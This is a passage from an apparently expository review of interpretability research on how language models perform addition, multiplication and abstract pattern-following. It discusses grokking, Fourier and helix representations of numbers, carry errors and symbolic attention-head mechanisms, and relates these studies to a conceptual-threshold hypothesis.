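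Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that uses its weights more efficiently. Memorising more training pairs requires larger weights, but the generalising circuit needs the same weights for any number of pairs, so it becomes the more efficient solution once there is enough data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account also correctly predicted ungrokking, in which a network that had generalised falls back on memory, and semi-grokking, in which a network generalises late and only in part.

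This would also be a threshold, but it depends on how much memorising demands of the network rather than on links between concepts. We can compare it roughly with the percolation formula, which predicts that for 113 numbers, the pairs should join into a large cluster once the network has seen 1/113 of them, or 0.9%. For 401 numbers, the share should be about 3.5 times smaller. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks with 113 numbers generalised from 30% of the pairs but not from 20%, and networks with 401 numbers generalised from 20% but not from 10%. The necessary share was therefore far higher than the formula predicts, and it fell by a factor of three at most. The formula describes how a learner finds out which things belong together, and learning to add evidently requires more than that.

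### Why language models may not grok

Grokking depends on training the network repeatedly on a small set of examples. When the training set contained 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised immediately. Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit additions, with newly drawn problems at every step. There are ten billion such problems, so they almost never repeated. The network's loss on training problems and on new ones fell together, and no grokking occurred. When they restricted the same task to 700 problems, grokking occurred again.

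A large language model is closer to the case with fresh problems, because its training text is so large that it processes most passages only once or a few times. Very common sums such as 2 + 2 = 4 are an exception, and a model could well memorise those first and learn a general method later.

Models can also learn suddenly without grokking. When trained on fresh five-digit problems, the transformer learned each of the answer's six digits in a separate, abrupt step. These steps appeared only as small bumps in the average loss, and one was hidden because it overlapped with another. Since the steps occur in the loss itself, exact-match scoring can't have created them.

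### Rough sizes and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found clock-like representations in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around as a clock does. They fine-tuned the model on problems such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it solved 99.7% of the test problems. Then they measured how much each component raised the score of every possible answer from 0 to 520.

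The contributions looked like waves. A component with a period of 2 raised all even numbers or all odd ones, and one with a period of 10 raised all numbers with the same last digit. Components with very long periods raised every number near the answer. Fourier features are representations of this kind, which encode a number as a position on one or more circles.

To compute 48 + 76, one component of the model can act like a dial with ten positions, on which 8 + 6 goes past ten and lands on 4, the last digit of the sum. If another component estimates the sum at about 125, only 124 fits both results. This method does not require the model to record the carry from the units column.

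Zhou and colleagues tested the division of labour by filtering out the long or the short waves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterwards:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From feedforward blocks only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The feedforward blocks do nearly all the estimating, and attention does most of the remainder calculation. The model's errors are consistent with this division. Without long waves in the feedforward blocks, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Its answers were off by less than 6 when attention had no short waves.

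In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum and the other computed its last digit. The estimate has to be within about 5 of the true sum, or the model can't tell 95 from 85 or 105.

Models without fine-tuning on addition made similar mistakes. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten 93% of the time, and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always were. But this is weak evidence for Fourier features, because a model that adds in columns and misses a carry is also off by ten. Only the filtering experiments distinguish the two methods, and Zhou and colleagues could run those only on a model whose internals they could access.

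They also found that the circles came from pretraining. When they trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from random weights, it formed no Fourier features and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from scratch. When the researchers gave it the pretrained model's token embeddings and kept them fixed, it learned much faster and reached 100% with all five seeds. So ordinary text had taught the pretrained model something about numbers that made addition easy to learn. This is the best support in the arithmetic literature for the idea that a model acquires the concepts first and the capability later, though the experiment doesn't show a critical amount.

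### The helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how the unmodified language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of all additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

In their account, a model represents a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 37, for example, lies at 180° on the first circle because it is odd, at 144° on the second, at 252° on the third and at 133° on the fourth. Each circle combined with the line makes a helix. For the circle with period 10, the helix is like a spiral staircase where each step lies directly above the one ten steps below. This representation takes nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle.

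They then describe how GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds a and b:

1. It represents a and b as helices at the positions of their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last position of the prompt.
3. The feedforward blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

To test the first step, the researchers gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal vector for that number with one calculated from the helix formula for the right number. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 units. Substituting the model's own vector for the right number raised it by 8.3, so the helix's nine quantities captured most of what the model uses. A standard statistical summary with nine quantities raised the score by 6.1, and a polynomial raised it by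 3.1. At some layers, a helix for the sum also described the vector at the last position better than a statistical summary with 27 quantities.

The helix did worse than the statistical summary on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models must also represent numbers in some other way. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only problems that the model got right, so their tests don't show what goes wrong in the fifth of additions that GPT-J fails.

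It is harder to prove that a model adds numbers by rotating around a circle than to prove that it represents them on one, because a circular representation doesn't by itself determine the calculation. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some small transformers trained on modular addition use a different procedure, which the researchers named "Pizza".

### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons apply narrow rules, rather than with one method. For 48 + 76, one neuron might respond when the result lies between 120 and 130, and another when both numbers are even. Many such rules together make 124 the most likely output, though no single rule gives the answer.

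One neuron in their analysis, in layer 30, raised the scores of "5", "005" and "05" more than those of any other number. They classified it as responding to results from 4 to 6 and to results of the form 005. But the ten numbers whose scores it raised most also included 948 and 891, which fit neither description. Such a rule is only approximate, and the model needs others to correct it.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. For example, "the result is even" is both a narrow rule and a Fourier feature with a period of 2. But if a model adds by representing numbers on circles, the same few components should work equally well for all numbers, whereas if it has learned separate rules, it should have good rules for some ranges of numbers and poor ones for others.

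### One sum through the layers of Llama-3-8B

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) traces addition through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solved 97.3% of additions with up to six digits. For each layer, Yan trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact, such as whether there is a carry, from the model's internal values. The layer numbers are averages over many problems, but they are easier to picture with a single example, such as 248 + 376 = 624.

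| Layers | What becomes readable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| up to 14 | form of the problem | two different numbers, the smaller one first |
| 14–19 | whether each column carries | the units and tens do, the hundreds don't |
| 16–19 | the sum, among ten neighbouring values | 624 and not 623 or 625 |
| 23–31 | the answer as the top candidate | "624" |
| after 28 | single digits of the sum, with high accuracy | 6, 2 and 4 |

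The order, with the carries before the sum, resembles the school method of addition but doesn't establish that the model uses it. In the school method, the carry from the units has to come before the carry from the tens, but probes could decode all the carries almost perfectly by the same layer, 19. The sum also became decodable at that layer. The carries can be worked out from the sum and the two numbers, so the carry signal may be a by-product.

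The probes for the sum also had to distinguish only ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit. They would have succeeded even if the model had computed just the last digit, on a ten-position dial.

Yan concludes that the model computes its answers rather than looking them up. The gradual progress through the layers supports that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with both the helix account and the bag of heuristics, since both describe a computation.

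### Carrying without columns

Some evidence suggests that transformers can carry in the ordinary sense. Yan cites Kruthoff (2024), in which a two-layer transformer learned to add columns of digits and pass on the carries. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in language models, even in some that read a three-digit number as a single token.

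Bolton and colleagues also describe a theory by Wen and colleagues (2026) that replaces the carry with an approximate quantity. For each column, take the sums of the columns to its right, divide the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and add the results:

carry potential = s₁/10 + s₂/100 + s₃/1,000 + …

The carry into a column is that column's carry potential rounded down. In 4,567 + 5,438, the hundreds, tens and units columns add up to 9, 9 and 15, so the carry potential of the thousands column is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.015 = 1.005 and the carry is 1. With 5,432 in place of 5,438, the carry potential is 0.999 and the carry is 0. If the model represents the carry potential only approximately, it will often get the wrong carry in cases like these and produce a digit that is off by one.

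Wen and colleagues found this pattern in ten-digit additions. Errors clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number and were rare elsewhere. Many of these problems contain runs of nines, which are also hard for a model that carries column by column. A sum such as 3,512 + 2,513 would separate the two theories. Its thousands column has a carry potential of 1.025, which is close to a whole number, but the carry comes directly from 5 + 5 in the hundreds column. The sum should therefore be hard for a model that rounds a noisy quantity but easy for one that carries column by column.

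### The same neurons for sums, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in any other sum, and then converting 14 into February. It doesn't count six places around a circle of twelve, even though language models represent the months on a circle.

The researchers found that the model combines the two numbers in the feedforward block of layer 18, and they swapped the internal result between prompts. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. For weekdays and hours, the swap worked at least 40% of the time. When they moved the result from a question about months into a sum, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the expected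 number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14.

The model often fails on questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?", but these swaps also showed that it has often added correctly and only failed to convert the total into a month. When the researchers took its internal results from months questions it had answered wrongly and moved them into a sum, 63% of the swaps produced the correct total, which is 30 in this example (10 for October plus 20).

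Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of sums with two large numbers. The questions about months, weekdays and hours depend on subsets of the same 28, plus one extra neuron for hours.

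The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron shifts the result in a certain direction around a circle, and their combined effect gives the correct position. One neuron responds to the sum of an even and an odd number, and another to the sum of two even numbers. Without these two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

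This comes close to the stricter standard for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues set. The internal sum is a single coarse quantity, and someone who knows it can often predict the answer in several tasks. But the study covers only one model and doesn't explain the conversion step. The researchers also had to make the Fourier features ten times as strong as normal to steer the model by changing those features alone, so other parts of the model seem to influence the result too.

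A network can also use the same circuit to add numbers and variables. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "b = 17, b + 19 = ?", with sums taken modulo 59. They excluded about 30% of the number pairs from training, whether written as digits or as variables. The network solved 99.4% of test problems that used these excluded pairs. When the researchers isolated the part that adds, it gave the right result for 99.9% of all number pairs. The attention heads only had to fetch each variable's value and pass it to this part.

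### Similar circles, different usefulness

Models as different as GPT-2 and Llama all place numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute these shared periods to the text itself, rather than to a discovery about arithmetic that every good learner makes. They found the same periods in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. People write round numbers more often than others, and this alone produces peaks at 2, 5 and 10.

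A peak doesn't mean that a model can use the information. All numbers ending in 3 may lie, on average, in a different place from those ending in 4, while the individual numbers scatter so widely that the two groups overlap. To test usefulness, Fu and colleagues trained probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfection:

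| Source of the representation | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

The three networks had about 300 million parameters each and trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer did.

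Fu and colleagues, two of whom led the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, point out that this weakens the part of the earlier research that relied on finding peaks. The filtering and patching experiments don't have this weakness, because in them researchers changed the internal values and observed the effect on the answer.

Fu and colleagues then altered the training text to test where usable circles come from. Shuffling the numbers at random, in proportion to how common they are, kept the peaks but made the circles unusable. Allowing at most two numbers in each stretch of text made remainders after division by 5 and 10 much harder to read from the model, and very short contexts also hurt. A model therefore needs to see numbers together with words and with other numbers. This agrees with the hypothesis's claim that relations between concepts matter, but the results also depended on the architecture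 and the training algorithm, which the percolation model leaves out.

Models can also learn usable circles by practicing addition. When a sum is too long for one token, the model has to work out each token as a remainder after division by 1,000, and circles form. When the sum fits in one token, several methods work, and whether circles form depends on the training algorithm.

### Errors in multiplication

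Multiplication remains harder for small models. Bolton and colleagues gave five of them 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit, and examined the mistakes digit by digit. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it was usually off by an even amount. Of 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. If the correct digit was 4, for example, the model might write 2 or 6, but seldom 5.

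| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 93 | 56 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 68 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44 | 29 |

Qwen3.5-2B also got the rough size right, with wrong answers off by 1.1% on average. In the highest columns, which only the largest products reach, most wrong digits were off by one, as with a faulty carry. But the theory of noisy carries didn't fit multiplication as a whole. For two-digit numbers, it predicted the errors less well than a constant error rate would have. This may be because carries in multiplication are much larger. The tens column in 99 × 99 carries 17, while a column in the addition of two numbers never carries more than 1.

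Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than exact digits, which fits the work on Fourier features. But a feature with a period of 2 for the whole product can't track the parity of the tens digit. It can't distinguish 124 from 134, because both are even, though their tens digits differ in parity. The model would need a feature with a period of 20 or a separate representation of each digit. The latter is plausible because Qwen models tokenize numbers digit by digit.

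The pattern is absent in Llama and Gemma, which may have been too inaccurate to show it. The evidence for it also comes entirely from outputs. Bolton and colleagues propose patching the internal values as a next step, which would show whether a parity signal remains when the digit is lost.

### One structure or many rules

Premise 1 is largely right for additions of small numbers. Neurons used for sums, months, weekdays and hours can't be a list of stored answers, and neither can a circuit that solves problems kept out of its training data. But "general structure" has to mean something looser than the procedure people learn at school. In Llama-3.1-8B, it consists of overlapping partial rules, one for parity, another for the remainder after division by 5, and others for size. The answer is the number that fits all of them.

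GPT-J is the hardest case because the evidence conflicts. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix explains most of how the model represents the numbers it adds, which suggests that it represents them all in the same way. But Razeghi and colleagues found that it adds common numbers more accurately than rare ones. Perhaps its method is general but it places rare numbers inaccurately on the helix, or perhaps it has extra rules for familiar numbers. One could test this by replacing the model's vector for a rare number with the one the helix formula gives. If the model then got the sums right that it had previously got wrong, the error would be in how it represents the number, not in how it adds.

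Some philosophers expect models to normally use a mixture of mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) say a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them, as in grokking, but they add that such circuits coexist with cruder heuristics. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and that several combinations of them may be enough for the same task. Llama-3.1-8B still solved 24% of its additions without the 28 neurons, so some other part of the model can evidently do some addition.

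The case for premise 1 is weaker for long numbers and for multiplication, where models' wrong answers have some properties of the correct answer but not others.

### How suddenly addition should arrive

If addition depended on one indivisible circuit, accuracy should rise for all numbers at about the same time. Related tasks such as counting months should improve with it, provided the model can already convert between months and numbers. If addition depended on hundreds of unrelated rules, accuracy should rise gradually, in some ranges of numbers before others.

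A few partial rules that work together can produce a jump as well. Suppose a model estimates a sum with errors that follow a bell curve, and then picks the number closest to its estimate that obeys the rules it knows. The table shows the percentage of exact answers:

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Estimate only | With odd or even | With the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
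| 10 | 4 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 68 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 31 | 95 |

A model whose estimate of a sum has an error with a standard deviation of 5 goes from 8% to 68% accuracy when it learns to work out the last digit. Without the estimate, a model that knew the last digit would be right at most about 10% of the time when adding two numbers below 100. This resembles the multiplication of skills more than percolation, because two or three parts are enough and each has a specific function.

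Researchers who followed training step by step saw sudden gains in separate parts of the task. In Nanda and colleagues' five-digit task, the loss for each digit of the answer dropped abruptly at its own time. Exoo and colleagues' network learned to add plain numbers first. It did this almost perfectly while still learning to look up variables, and it solved some of the harder combinations only later. The addition circuit was therefore ready before the network could use it in the full task. The 200 runs per model size on 40-digit addition showed that the random seed also matters.

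All of these are small networks trained on little besides addition. The studies of GPT-J and Llama examined only finished models, so they don't show when the circles, the estimates or the 28 neurons appeared. Pythia-6.9B would be a good model for studying this, since it uses a helix and its developers published checkpoints from its training. Researchers could fit the helix at each checkpoint and compare it with the model's accuracy. If the helix for the sum appeared long before accuracy rose, the model would have had the structure without a way to use it, which would count against premise 4. If both appeared within a few checkpoints of each other, the hypothesis would have passed its first test on arithmetic in a language model trained on ordinary text.

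## How models follow abstract rules

Abstract reasoning means inferring a rule from a few cases and applying it to new material. Arithmetic is an awkward test of this because most of the numbers researchers ask models to add appear many times in the training text. A rule such as "the third word repeats the first" applies to any words, including random fragments that never occur together. Such rules therefore test premise 1 of the conceptual-threshold hypothesis, that capabilities rest on general structure, more cleanly than sums do. Psychologists used similar patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

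### One problem in three stages

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, completes problems like this one:

- iac ilege iac
- ptest yi ptest
- ks ixe …

The rows follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". In other problems the pattern is ABB, and the model has to repeat the second item. The researchers drew the tokens at random, so associations between them don't reveal the answer. Llama solved 95% of the problems after two complete rows, compared with the 50% expected from copying one of the last row's two tokens at random.

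According to Yang and colleagues, three kinds of attention head do the work:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, act at the last item of each complete row. At the second "iac", such a head searches the row for a matching token and finds it in first place. It then copies the place of the match instead of the token. The result is a label that means "same as the first item", or A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in intermediate layers, act at the end of the prompt. They collect the labels from the ends of the two complete rows and predict that the next item is also an A.
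3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, look in the unfinished row for the item that has the role A and copy it, which gives "ks".

The label works like a variable in algebra because it stays the same whatever token fills the role. It also works like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of a value rather than the value itself. For the last stage to work, the model must already have linked the role A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that the model makes this link by adding a vector for the role to the vector for the token. Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found that models add vectors in this way when they track which attribute belongs to which entity.

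### Moving the role without the token

To separate roles from tokens, the researchers wrote a second prompt with the same tokens in a different order: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The answer is again "ks", but "iac" at the end of the first row now has the role B. They then used activation patching to copy a head's output at the row ends from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries only the token, nothing should change, because the token is the same in both. If it carries the role, the model should treat the first prompt as an ABB problem and shift towards "ixe". They measured the shift as

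score = (ixe − ks, after patching) − (ixe − ks, before patching)

where each token stands for the model's output score for it. A positive result doesn't mean that the answer changes. If "ks" leads by 5 units before the patch and by 4 after it, the score is 1 and the model still answers "ks".

Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. Patching at the row ends identified a small set of heads in early layers, and the same patching at the end of the prompt identified another set in intermediate layers. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and swapped only the two tokens of the unfinished row, which identified heads in later layers. They set the detection threshold so that the probability of even one false detection by chance was below 5%.

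Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after they had removed nearly all the heads in the model.

The heads also attended to the right places. For instance, at the end of a complete row they attended to the first item in ABA problems and to the second in ABB problems. These patterns were sharper in the second row than in the first, so one complete row already helped the model process the next.

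A further test compared the heads' outputs across many prompts. If a head represents roles, its outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same. If it represents tokens, they should be similar whenever the token is the same. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the measured similarities:

| Heads | Prediction from roles | Prediction from tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
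| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads evidently keep some information about the token. But when researchers trained a simple classifier on prompts with entirely different tokens, it could still identify the role from these heads' outputs in 98.6% of cases and from the symbolic induction heads' outputs in 98.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

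The model's errors fit the account less well. When Llama answered wrongly, the correlation with roles in the symbol abstraction heads was only slightly lower than when it answered correctly (0.47 against 0.52). The correlation in the symbolic induction heads fell more, from 0.63 to 0.49. So in many of the failures, it seems that the first stage worked almost normally and something later went wrong.

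### GPT-2 and its successors

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 other open models. With ten complete rows in the prompt, every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model solved the task almost perfectly and had all three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly. They had very few significant symbol abstraction heads for ABA problems and none for ABB problems.

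The researchers suggest that the mechanism may emerge only when the model or its training data reaches a certain scale. Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, since the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has 2 billion. Gemma-2 is also five years newer and differs in its training text and design. All four GPT-2 models did have significant heads for the two later stages. If these heads work as they do in Llama, GPT-2 lacked only the first stage. But GPT-2 seldom follows the rule, so the heads may be doing something else.

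Independent work on three model families suggests that a model can have the mechanism before it answers well. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel tracked the three stages as the number of examples in the prompt increased, and detected them well before accuracy was high. The causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching in values from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none.

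For the second of these gains, the initial 1% accuracy doesn't measure ability, because a prompt without examples doesn't contain the rule. The patch specifies which rule to follow, and the result shows that the later stages can apply it. Wessel reached up to 86% accuracy by inserting a function vector, an internal vector that encodes the task demonstrated by a set of examples. The function vector could largely replace the second stage, but only if the retrieval stage was intact.

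The heads that produce function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads. In Llama, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the scores for the two. The correlation with scores for ordinary induction heads, which match literal tokens, was only 0.11. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that function-vector heads often develop from ordinary induction heads during training, so symbolic induction heads may develop from them too.

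### From repeated tokens to analogies

Repetition is about the simplest relation, and Yang and colleagues tested Llama on two harder kinds of problem. In letter-string analogies, either the last letter of a group moves one place forward in the alphabet ("i j k" becomes "i j l") or the first letter moves one place back ("j k l" becomes "i k l"). The model solved 99.2% of the forward problems and 82.0% of the backward ones. In verbal analogies, it had to continue a series of synonyms or antonyms, as in "impoverished : poor, courageous : brave, lazy : …". It preferred the right word to a word with the opposite relation in 77.0% of the synonym problems and 88.4% of the antonym problems.

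The same three stages appeared across the layers in the same order, but often in different heads. The researchers compared each head's score on one kind of problem with its score on another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model relies on the same heads to the same degree for both kinds.

| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
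| Forward and backward letters | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| Repetition and letters | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Repetition and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

Llama seems to use the same overall procedure for each task, but with partly different components. These numbers are not high throughout, although they should be if the model had one general mechanism for handling variables. For example, the symbolic induction heads that matter for synonyms tend not to matter for antonyms, and vice versa.

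The feedforward blocks also contribute, and in the letter problems they had their main effect after the retrieval heads. The model apparently retrieves the letter "y" first and then changes it to "z". Its knowledge of the alphabet is separate from the mechanism that selects which letter to change.

### Training the mechanism from scratch

Nobody has tracked these heads through the training of a large model. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks directly on the task so that they could vary the conditions and watch the mechanism form. Webb also co-wrote the Llama study.

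Each prompt had five tokens, which made up one complete row and the first two items of another, and the network had to predict the sixth. Li and Webb's main network was a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, like the smallest GPT-2. It formed three symbol abstraction heads in its first layer, whereas the smallest GPT-2, trained on web text, showed no robust sign of them. This architecture and number of parameters are therefore enough to form such heads, at least in a network that learns nothing else. A smaller network may also be enough, since Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) report in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* that a two-layer model learned to complete abstract templates.

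The network did not form the other two kinds of head, symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. It stored the first and second items of the unfinished row in separate parts of its internal vector, one for each role. In later layers, it swapped their contents for ABA problems and otherwise left them unchanged, so the right token ended up in the part the network reads its answer from. Li and Webb suspect that these heads need more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this, so their experiment only addresses how the first stage arises.

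To measure whether a network had a general representation of the rule, they averaged its internal values at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. In a new ABA prompt, they then replaced one average with the other, in every layer at once:

new value = old value − ABA average + ABB average

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network, after the change, gives the answer the opposite rule requires. It is high only if the same change works for all tokens, so a network with a separate solution for each token should score low.

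They varied the training data in four ways:

- *Number of training prompts.* With 10,000 different tokens, the flip rate was almost 0% after training on 200 prompts and 100% after training on 100,000 or more. The networks with few prompts memorised them and failed on new ones.
- *Vocabulary.* The flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more.
- *Number of rules.* With 100 tokens, adding more rules raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. The two original rules have three items each and the ten new ones have five, so longer patterns may have contributed.
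- *Bias.* In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B. The flip rate fell from 98% without such tokens to almost 0% when every token had a fixed role, although accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near 100%.

In each case, the general representation formed when the data made other solutions hard to learn. With fixed roles, for example, a network only needs to look at the third token. If that is a B-token, the network can repeat the last item without comparing anything. Li and Webb tested for this by swapping the roles at test time. Networks with 100 tokens and fixed roles then failed, but those with a large vocabulary succeeded at every level of bias.

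A network could pass the reversed test without comparing tokens, by choosing the item in the unfinished row that belongs to the same group as the third token. Exchanging the groups doesn't break this shortcut, because it changes both rows in the same way. Direct comparison is probably easier with thousands of tokens, though, since the shortcut requires learning which group each one belongs to.

### A change that accuracy does not show

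With 50 or 100 tokens, the networks first learned a solution that worked on new prompts without a general representation of the rule. The flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had neared its maximum. With 500 tokens or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together.

Li and Webb attribute the early solution to first-order statistics, meaning properties of individual tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the unbiased data no single token says anything about the rule. A network could have memorised which complete rows go with which rule, however, and simple counting shows when this is feasible. A vocabulary of V tokens allows 2V(V − 1) different complete rows, and the training set for this experiment contained 2 million prompts:

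| Vocabulary | Possible complete rows | Average appearances of each | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | close to 100% |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 0.01 | close to 100% |

The general representation appears at about the point when memorising rows becomes impractical. A network might equally have learned 50 separate checks, one for each token that can recur. Learning these checks would also get harder as the vocabulary grows.

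This resembles grokking, except that accuracy on new prompts hardly changes and the shift can be detected only with the intervention. Li and Webb did not use weight decay, which favours compact solutions, but they did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and may have had a similar effect.

The late rise may also be less sudden than it looks, because the flip rate counts only full flips in the output and misses smaller shifts. Plotting the average shift the intervention causes at each point in training would show how abrupt the change is.

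Size had the opposite effect from the one in the famous scaling curves. With 50 tokens, the standard network of 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer network with half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but by then its flip rate was already 96%. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for the early solution and had to learn the general one directly.

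The results are mixed for the conceptual-threshold hypothesis. The experiment with 10,000 tokens seems to support it, because with too few prompts the network had neither the general representation nor the ability to solve new problems, and with enough it had both. If each pair of consecutive tokens is treated as a link, the percolation formula predicts a threshold of 10,000 pairs, or 5,000 prompts. This lies within the observed range of 200 to 100,000, but many other predictions would too.

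The results with small vocabularies are harder to reconcile with the idea that generalisation requires a critical number of relations. With 50 tokens, the same formula gives a threshold of 50 pairs. A single training step of 24 prompts contains about that many, yet the network did not develop the general representation until long after it had become accurate. It generalised sooner when trained on more tokens, but not when given more data about the same few. The threshold in this experiment depends on whether an easier solution is available, not on whether the network has been trained on enough connections.

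### Symbols without attention

Transformers compare tokens by multiplying vectors, and they use separate vectors to find information and to pass it on. Both features seem well suited to handling variables, so Li and Webb removed them one at a time. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or more. It was 100% in all five runs of a plain multilayer network without attention. That network took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

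Learning this rule therefore doesn't require an attention pattern that forms suddenly, although such a pattern may still explain the timing in transformers. The plain network's task was easier than a language model's, because every prompt had the same five positions and the network could learn separate weights for each. Li and Webb don't yet know how the network represents the roles.

They found much the same on a second task. A network reads two pairs, such as "Alice friendly" and "Bob tall", and has to answer "tall" when the prompt ends with "Bob". The experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of names and attributes. When every token had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%, and with only five tokens it was 23%. A plain network again reached 100%.

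### Altered analogies and ConceptARC

If models reason with general symbols, changing the material should have little effect on their accuracy. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT models with letter-string problems in unfamiliar forms, such as a reordered alphabet. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replied that the altered problems also require counting places in a strange alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could write and run code. Llama's division of labour makes this reply plausible, because a model could recognise that the last letter moves one place forward and still fail to find the next letter in an alphabet it has never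 used.

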